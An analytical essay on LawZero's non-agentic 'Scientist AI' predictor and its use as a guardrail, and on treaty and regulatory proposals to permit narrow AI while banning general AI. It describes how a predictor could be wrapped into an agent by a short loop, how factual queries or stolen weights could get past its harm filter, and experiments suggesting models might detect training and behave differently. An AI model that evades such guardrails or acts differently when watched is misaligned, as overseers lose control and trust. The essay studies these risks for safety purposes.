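Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. *Affordances* are the actions available to a system. *Goal-directedness* means preferring one state of the world to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns how often each category occurs has no such preference, but it gains one if its designers count mistakes about one category twice.

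Scientist AI's designers think an AI system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances to pose a serious risk of escaping human control. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but lack goal-directedness and have hardly any affordances, since it can only output a probability. Removing either goal-directedness or affordances should be enough, but the designers restrict both in case one restriction fails.

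To keep goals from forming during training, LawZero requires what it calls *consequence invariance*, which means that the training signal must never depend on what happens after someone uses a prediction. Suppose a developer rewarded a traffic forecaster whenever its forecasts came true. The forecaster might learn to announce traffic jams that its announcements help to cause. Scoring it only on last year's records removes that incentive, because its forecasts can't change last year's traffic.

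The rule also forbids developers from choosing between two versions of the predictor based on which did better in use. New observations can enter the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records. The predictor would keep no memory between questions, so it could not easily pursue a long-term project.

### How it would propose experiments

Scientist AI would rank experiments by expected information gain, a measure some laboratory software already uses. Calculating this for every possible experiment would be slow, so the 2025 proposal is to train a network to estimate it from simulated cases. For each case, a program picks a candidate experiment, draws a theory according to its weight, and draws a result that the theory makes likely. After training on many such cases, the network can estimate how informative a new experiment would be. A second network learns to suggest experiments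 with high estimates. People then carry out these experiments and add the results to the data.

Fornasiere and colleagues stress that the system has no drive to learn more. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages them without trying to find out which is right. Any attempt to find out has to come from people or from the code around the predictor. However, a network that suggests informative experiments does favour some outcomes over others. Bengio and colleagues see a risk that a system could propose tampering with its sources of information, and they would exclude such proposals from the allowed experiments.

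The network would have to plan several steps ahead to suggest experiments that need preparation. Bengio and colleagues concede that asking Scientist AI for plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents. The danger is small if the plans involve only laboratory work, but it would be larger for a research programme that depended on funding and permits.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI to train smaller networks that know only the relevant field but inherit some of the larger system's ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

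### A guardrail for other agents

LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail, a program that checks another AI system's actions before they take effect. *AI Safety (2026)* gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor would estimate the chance that the patch causes harm, and separate code would block it if the risk was too high. If the safety rules were ambiguous, the predictor would consider every plausible reading of them.

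The predictor's own answers would go through a similar check. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the probability of harm if the system releases an answer, *p*₁, with the probability if it withholds the answer, *p*₀. The system withholds the answer if

ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. A rise from 1% to 2% gives a difference of 0.7. A rise from 0.001% to 0.1% gives 4.6, although it adds only about a tenth as many percentage points. The rule is therefore good at catching answers that make a remote danger much more likely.

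LawZero illustrates this with a user who asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that giving the user this answer would lead to harm, so the system returns only "noprediction".

Withholding an answer is not always safe, for instance when a doctor needs advice about a dying patient, and the 2026 paper says such cases need a separate analysis. Many answers that each carry an acceptable risk could also add up to a large risk. According to the 2025 proposal, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI system it guards, so LawZero would have to keep up with the leading laboratories, whose agents keep improving. *AI Safety* recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

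A guardrail doesn't separate scientific capability from strategic competence, though, because a laboratory that uses one still has a general agent doing the research under supervision.

### Can a predictor stay a predictor?

A predictor can easily be used as an agent. A program that classifies chess moves as good or bad becomes a chess player if someone always plays the move it rates highest, even though nothing inside the program has changed. On this view, whether a system counts as non-agentic depends more on how people use it than on the system itself.

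A reasonable reply is that the training method matters too. A network rewarded for raising a company's share price over several years learns to push the world in a particular direction. Training on fixed records encourages this much less. Many training methods fall between these two, and Scientist AI would be close to the safer end. But the chess example still shows that a good judge of moves has most of what a player needs, and similarly, a predictor that can accurately judge whether a takeover plan would succeed has most of what a strategist needs.

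Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could turn the predictor into an agent. A user asks it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened, and asks again. A short program could automate these steps without further training the predictor. If Branwen is right that agents outcompete tools, someone would have a reason to write that program.

LawZero's answer is to control access. Fornasiere and colleagues think a public version might be safe if users could ask only factual questions and could not ask about the behaviour of agents. A second copy of the system would filter out dangerous requests. This would help, but an attacker could still ask, "If I send this message, will the network fail within an hour?" The question is factual and does not ask about an agent's behaviour, so only the second copy's estimate of harm could block it. Anyone who obtained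 the predictor's weights could remove that check. Bengio and colleagues agree that technical measures are not enough and also call for laws and treaties.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions of the predictor as current research. Any goals in these extensions would be in separate code that people could read and change. This is safer than having goals hidden in a network's weights, but the extensions also confirm that a small addition can make the predictor an agent.

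### Does finding theories take goal-directed search?

The averaging formula needs a supply of good theories, and if Gillen and Barnett are right, finding them takes a goal-directed system. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. The searcher can measure the height of any spot they visit, but may never visit the highest one. They suggest giving the system every theory that scientists have already proposed, so that it at least doesn't overlook those. That wouldn't have helped a system find quantum mechanics in 1890, because nobody had proposed it yet.

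LawZero's later design leaves the search to a generator that can suggest anything, including misleading or self-serving arguments. A neutral estimator then judges each suggestion. Similarly, AlphaProof searches for proofs and Lean checks them, but the estimator, unlike Lean, is a neural network that makes mistakes. A generator that searched hard enough for highly rated arguments might find some that the estimator overrates.

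I doubt that this search requires general strategic competence. A theory's score depends on its length and its fit to fixed data, so acquiring money or influence would not raise the score. The search could resemble chess in this respect, even if some of the theories were about people. No one has tested whether it could find a theory as original as quantum mechanics.

### Predictions that change what they predict

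A forecast can influence the event it predicts. LawZero's example is a World Cup player who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make sure of it. Even a system without goals can face a version of this problem. Suppose that if it publishes a 5% chance that a bank will fail, customers stay calm and the chance is 5%, but if it publishes 90%, they withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to give, but the choice may decide whether the bank survives.

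One solution in the 2025 proposal is to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This works well for predicting whether an alloy will crack, because the forecast doesn't affect the result. It is less useful for predictions about a bank, because a regulator wants to know what will happen after the forecast comes out.

The 2026 design instead asks the predictor what would follow from each possible forecast. Separate code then chooses among the forecasts that would come true, using a rule that people can inspect, such as picking the one that leads to the least harm. Someone is then deliberately steering the outcome, but the steering is visible. Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions as an open problem.

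A question may also assume something impossible. Probability theory then allows any answer, so a hidden preference could determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system reject such questions, along with those whose assumptions are extremely unlikely.

### How strong is the safety theorem?

A predictor could also acquire a harmful goal by accident during training. The 2025 proposal gives one reason to think this unlikely: a theory with a hidden agenda needs extra instructions, and ten extra bits reduce its weight by a factor of 1,024. The 2026 paper adds a theorem about the predictor as a whole:

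P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

If randomly initialised networks were sorted into groups with similar scores on the training objective, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous networks within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

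Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The predictor would have to misjudge the risk 10,000 times to let the chatbot harm 100 users over 100 conversation turns each. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the chance of making all of them would be 10^−20,000.

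This number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The illustration is still misleading, because errors in a single network often have the same cause. A predictor that always underestimated slow manipulation could make all 10,000 mistakes because of that one flaw.

Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* is small because training never rewards harmful consequences. This is plausible, but nobody can directly calculate *C* or *R*. Random networks are almost never as accurate as a trained one, so researchers can't sample accurate networks at random and count the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues accept that tests could refute a low estimate of *R* but could not confirm it on their own.

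The theorem also measures danger by the probabilities an ideal predictor would give with the same data, so a hazard the data don't reveal would not count. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. I would treat the theorem as a clear statement of what has to be true for the design to be safe, and as weak evidence that those things are true.

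### What LawZero had built by late 2026

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists. It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and test core components of Scientist AI at scale.

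The papers on Scientist AI contain designs, arguments and proofs, but no results from a trained version, so nobody can yet say how well it would predict the outcome of an experiment or whether it would outperform human scientists. In November 2026, Be Giant reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

In published experiments on Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion weights, LawZero researchers switched off part of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed a particular sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy, and could also learn from examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, so a model might use such signals to detect that it is in training and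 behave differently. This is a reason to worry about current models, but it doesn't test LawZero's alternative.

LawZero's first guardrails may also differ from the full design. The 2025 proposal is to build early versions by adapting existing language models, which have already learned to imitate people. Only the long-term version would learn from scratch, so a good result from an adapted model would be weak evidence about that version.

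### Does knowing strategy without acting count as separation?

If Scientist AI worked as its designers hope, it would have broad scientific ability without agency. It would still need extensive knowledge of strategy, including an accurate picture of how power works, because a guardrail has to identify deceptive plans and predict whether they would succeed. But it would have no tendency to use this knowledge for itself.

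General strategic competence includes forming plans and carrying them out. The predictor alone does neither, so in that strict sense its scientific capability would be separate from strategic competence. But the separation depends on what people connect to it. Turning Scientist AI into a strategist would take only a goal, a source of suggestions and a short program that queries the predictor repeatedly, whereas with AlphaFold someone would have to supply nearly all the relevant knowledge and reasoning.

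A predictor without goals would have no reason to turn against its operators, which is a real gain if that is the main worry. It offers much less protection against operators who want a strategist.

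## Rules that would permit narrow AI and forbid general AI

Building a predictor without goals does little to stop an operator who wants a strategist, but a law might. Under several proposals, governments would ban the most capable general systems but allow scientific tools. For such a law to work, narrow systems must exist, and officials must be able to tell whether a system is permitted, preferably before anyone trains it.

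### Three ways to draw the line

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people can do so safely. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition. The paper is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

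Since nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, the draft mainly limits the computing power used in training. It counts floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs:

- Below 10^22 operations, developers need no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only listed methods.
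- Above 10^24, the coalition forbids training. For further training of existing models, the limit is 10^23.

Specialised systems get no automatic exemption from these limits. The coalition's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars, but the United States or China could veto its decision.

The draft would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose systems, because such methods would let developers do more with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. The draft would permit and encourage research on specific applications, including drug discovery and materials science, as long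 as the work doesn't advance general cognitive abilities.

*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, instead draws its line where three properties coincide:

- *Autonomy*: the system can carry out tasks with many steps, or complex actions that matter in the real world, without much human oversight, or could easily be made to.
- *Generality*: it has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for, and can learn new ones.
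- *Intelligence*: it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do so across a broad range.

If a system is strong in only one property, its developer can train it freely, though releasing it might require a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. If it is strong in two, the developer must register it and submit to independent audits before releasing it. If it is strong in all three, the developer needs permission even to train it. Aguirre would also cap all systems at 10^27 operations in training and 10^20 operations per second in use.

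Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI* adds a financial deterrent. The developer of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody had been careless. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive. To count as passive, a system must have very little ability to act, even after modest modification. Scientist AI might fail that test, because a short program could turn it into an agent.

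*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would forbid AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, and unbounded AI, as well as limit general intelligence, according to *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024). In a policy brief, ControlAI proposes that national regulators license developers whose models exceed certain thresholds for computing power and for scores on general intelligence tests.

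### Sorting real systems by size

Some developers publish the number of operations used in training, and a short calculation gives a rough figure for other systems. Training a large language model takes about six operations per weight for each token. The same rule works for a DNA model if each letter counts as a token. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters, so its training took about 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion = 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

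ESM3 is a similar model for proteins and can also design them. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, reported using 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train the largest version. AlphaFold 2 trained for about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, which could have performed at most 7.5 × 10^21 operations in that time. AlphaProof's 80,000 TPU-days of reinforcement learning come to very roughly 10^24 operations, depending on the type of chip and how efficiently it ran.

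Among general models, Meta's Llama 2 (2023) has 70 billion weights and was trained on two trillion tokens, which implies about 8 × 10^23 training operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

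If developers trained these systems again under the proposed rules, they would probably fare as follows:

| System | Training operations | Draft agreement | Aguirre's strong properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Under 10^22 | No approval needed | Intelligence |
| ESM3 | 1.1 × 10^24 | Banned unless exempted | Intelligence, perhaps generality |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned unless exempted | Intelligence, perhaps generality |
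| AlphaProof | Roughly 10^24 | Approval needed, possibly banned | Intelligence, perhaps generality |
| Llama 2 | 8 × 10^23 | Approval needed | Generality |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Banned if above 10^24 | All three |

The draft's main limit therefore blocks two narrow biology models but permits a model that can discuss law and office politics. The limit is based on computing power, which measures how much training a system received, whatever the subject. The coalition could exempt the biology models, but its officials would then be judging case by case whether a model is narrow.

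A ban on general models could give companies a reason to build a mathematics-only prover on the scale of the leading general models, but they would need an exemption to do it.

Aguirre's caps have the opposite problem. The training cap would not have stopped most of the Claude models released in 2026, because they were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is at least ten times below the cap.

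His speed limit is also far above what the Navier–Stokes proof seems to have required. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 400,000 tokens per second while working on it. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but if it used a trillion weights for each token, writing the tokens took about 8 × 10^17 operations per second, less than 1% of the limit. Reading messages and files would add to the total, but the total would have to grow more than a hundredfold to reach the limit.

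Keep The Future Human presents the caps as a barrier against runaway superintelligence and calls computing power a blunt tool for anything less extreme. Aguirre intends the three properties, rather than the caps, to deal with today's general models.

### Sorting them by what they can do

Aguirre's properties come closer to the distinction between scientific and strategic ability. *Keep the Future Human* classifies AlphaFold as intelligent but not general, and GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor intelligent by its standard. A leading model that a university uses only for mathematics would still count as autonomous, because someone could easily have it do other work.

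The biology models are harder to classify as narrow or general. Evo 2 can predict the effects of mutations in a gene without special training, which is a sign of generality. But all its tasks involve genetic sequences, and Aguirre doesn't define how wide a "wide scope" has to be. If Evo 2 counted as general, it would require registration and audits, which seem reasonable for a powerful DNA model even though it has no strategic competence.

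Whether AlphaProof is general depends on whether the term applies to the trained system or to the method that produced it. Aguirre counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered several games, as general, although a copy trained on chess can't play Go without new training. AlphaProof is narrow as a trained system, but its method could also count as general, since it descends from AlphaZero's.

To stop developers from hiding a large model behind a small one, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* also counts the operations used to train any model that helped produce the training data. AlphaProof's total would then include the training of Gemini, which translated its practice problems. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest Gemini model of 2023 took about 5 × 10^25 operations. If the translator was that large, AlphaProof's official total would be around 50 times that of its own training run,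 though still well below the cap.

*A Narrow Path* would probably allow AlphaFold under its limit on general intelligence, since AlphaFold can't take a general test. But its ban on AI that improves AI, read literally, could forbid the training of AlphaFold 2 and AlphaProof, although neither is the kind of self-improving AI that the plan is meant to stop. AlphaFold 2 learned partly from its own predictions, and Gemini helped to train AlphaProof. In a discussion of the plan, one of its defenders explained that the ban covers only "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code by hand. That still includes AlphaFold 2, and a critic replied that it includes nearly all useful AI.

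### Can developers game the definitions?

A legal rule often relies on a measurable proxy that only roughly matches its purpose. LawAI, a research institute that studies AI and law, calls this mismatch "governance misspecification". It lets a developer who wants to evade the rule meet the measurable requirement while ignoring what the rule is for.

One way around a limit on training would be to add software to a small model. The blog post *Turing Police* suggests that a model as modest as Google's Gemma 4 might come close to a much more powerful one if run in the right loop with tools. The draft agreement limits training, so it would not count that software. Another way would be to have a large model write lessons for a new small one. Aguirre's accounting covers this, but the draft's definition of a training run appears to count only the computing power that adjusts the new model's weights.

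The exemption for specific applications could be the easiest to exploit, because whether it applies depends on how far abilities spread from one domain to another. If a company trained a general model on protein structures and called the work drug discovery, an official would have to decide whether a spillover of a few points, like the one Liu and colleagues measured, counts as advancing general cognitive abilities.

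The European Union already faces a milder version of this problem. Its guidelines presume that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* argues that the largest ESM3 model qualifies because protein sequences are a kind of language. It also argues that biological models like ESM3 are general enough to fall under the law even if "language" means only human language. These arguments are meant to bring a risky biological model under safety rules, but under a treaty that banned general AI, the same reasoning could make it illegal.

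Giftson T (2025), in *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, found some of ControlAI's definitions vague and its rules on capabilities technically unsound. Clearer wording would help, but AI changes so quickly that any definition will need revision. Revising definitions has become harder in the United States. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision weakened federal agencies' power to interpret the laws they enforce, so Congress has to get the definitions right in the law itself.

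Supporters of thresholds can reply that imperfect lines are normal. LawAI compares thresholds to speed limits, which are useful even though nothing special happens between 65 and 66 miles per hour. The draft agreement would also let the head of its technical body change a computing limit immediately for security reasons, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

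This is a good defence of thresholds in general, but the speed-limit comparison only partly fits. A car's speed is closely related to the damage it can do in a crash, while the computing power used in training is a much weaker guide to whether a system can plan against people, as the comparison of Llama 2 with ESM3 shows. In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's director says there is no science of intelligence that would let people predict what a given amount of computing power will produce. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it also makes any particular limit hard to justify.

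### Misuse, reuse and countries that stay out

Narrow tools can also do serious harm. A model that designs useful proteins might help someone design a toxin, even if the model has no strategic competence. The draft's limits would often not cover such models, because biological models can be small. Under the draft, someone could train a protein model with 3 billion weights, the largest size in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, on more than 500 billion tokens without asking for approval.

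Aguirre accepts that tools are risky. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* recommends strong restrictions on what developers may release publicly, because users can usually remove the safeguards from an open model. Aguirre's answer to whether society can manage such tools is "a clear...maybe". Rules that permit narrow AI would therefore need separate rules against misuse alongside them, and these might have to be strictest for some of the narrowest systems.

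Another objection is that a laboratory can reuse one general model for many subjects instead of paying for several narrow ones. Aguirre expects companies to respond to a cap by making smaller systems better and more specialised. That is plausible for subjects with good training data, but a ban would not create such data for the others.

The draft agreement reduces this drawback by letting people keep using existing general models. This concession was easier to make in 2025, and it becomes harder the longer governments wait. Scher and colleagues say that if a model can already automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would require more invasive measures. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they are given.

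Countries that stay out of an agreement are the biggest practical problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, other developers might need a couple of years to catch up. They admit that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead in AI and some beneficial capabilities.

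The draft would make staying out less attractive by giving members supervised access to AI chips, while outsiders would face export controls and possibly sanctions. As a last resort, it would allow cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities being used to build superintelligence. Aguirre replies that an AI race only decides which country superintelligence takes over first. This should persuade a government that believes nobody can control superintelligence, but a government that thinks its own laboratories can control it still has a reason to race.

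*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international restraint, but less so about domestic regulation. It notes that the specialised supply chain for AI chips gives governments considerable leverage. That leverage helps with enforcement against large projects, but it doesn't create the political will, which Scher and colleagues agree is missing.

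### How much medicine needs general AI?

The case for a ban is much stronger if narrow tools can deliver most of what people want from AI. Aguirre thinks they can. Keep The Future Human argues that "we may lose surprisingly little", because biologists and chemists already exist and mainly need better tools. It concedes that cures would take longer without AGI and calls this a real drawback.

The claim depends partly on how "Tool AI" is defined. Aguirre's definition covers much more than systems like AlphaFold, since it includes general systems that only answer questions and general systems at human level. He would also allow people to combine several components into a system that is both general and highly capable, as long as it stays under strict human control. Such a system could have much of the strategic competence that the rules are meant to exclude. Its safety would then depend on human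 supervisors rather than on the narrowness of its parts.

If "narrow" means systems like AlphaFold, the evidence supports a weaker claim about what narrow AI can do, because Co-Scientist and Robin both relied on general-purpose language models to suggest treatments. But clinical trials may slow medicine more than the search for treatments does, since they take years whether a general or a narrow system proposed the drug.

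The disagreement depends on how many deaths general AI would prevent and how much delaying it would lower the risk of human extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that general AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths beyond what narrow tools could prevent. A ten-year delay would then mean 60 million more deaths, or 0.75% of a world population of eight billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

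Scher and colleagues, who note that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, would consider that threshold easy to meet. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand would reject the delay, because even removing the risk completely would not save enough lives to outweigh those lost to the delay. The better narrow tools turn out to be, the fewer lives would be lost to a delay, and the easier it would be to justify, even to people who consider extinction unlikely.
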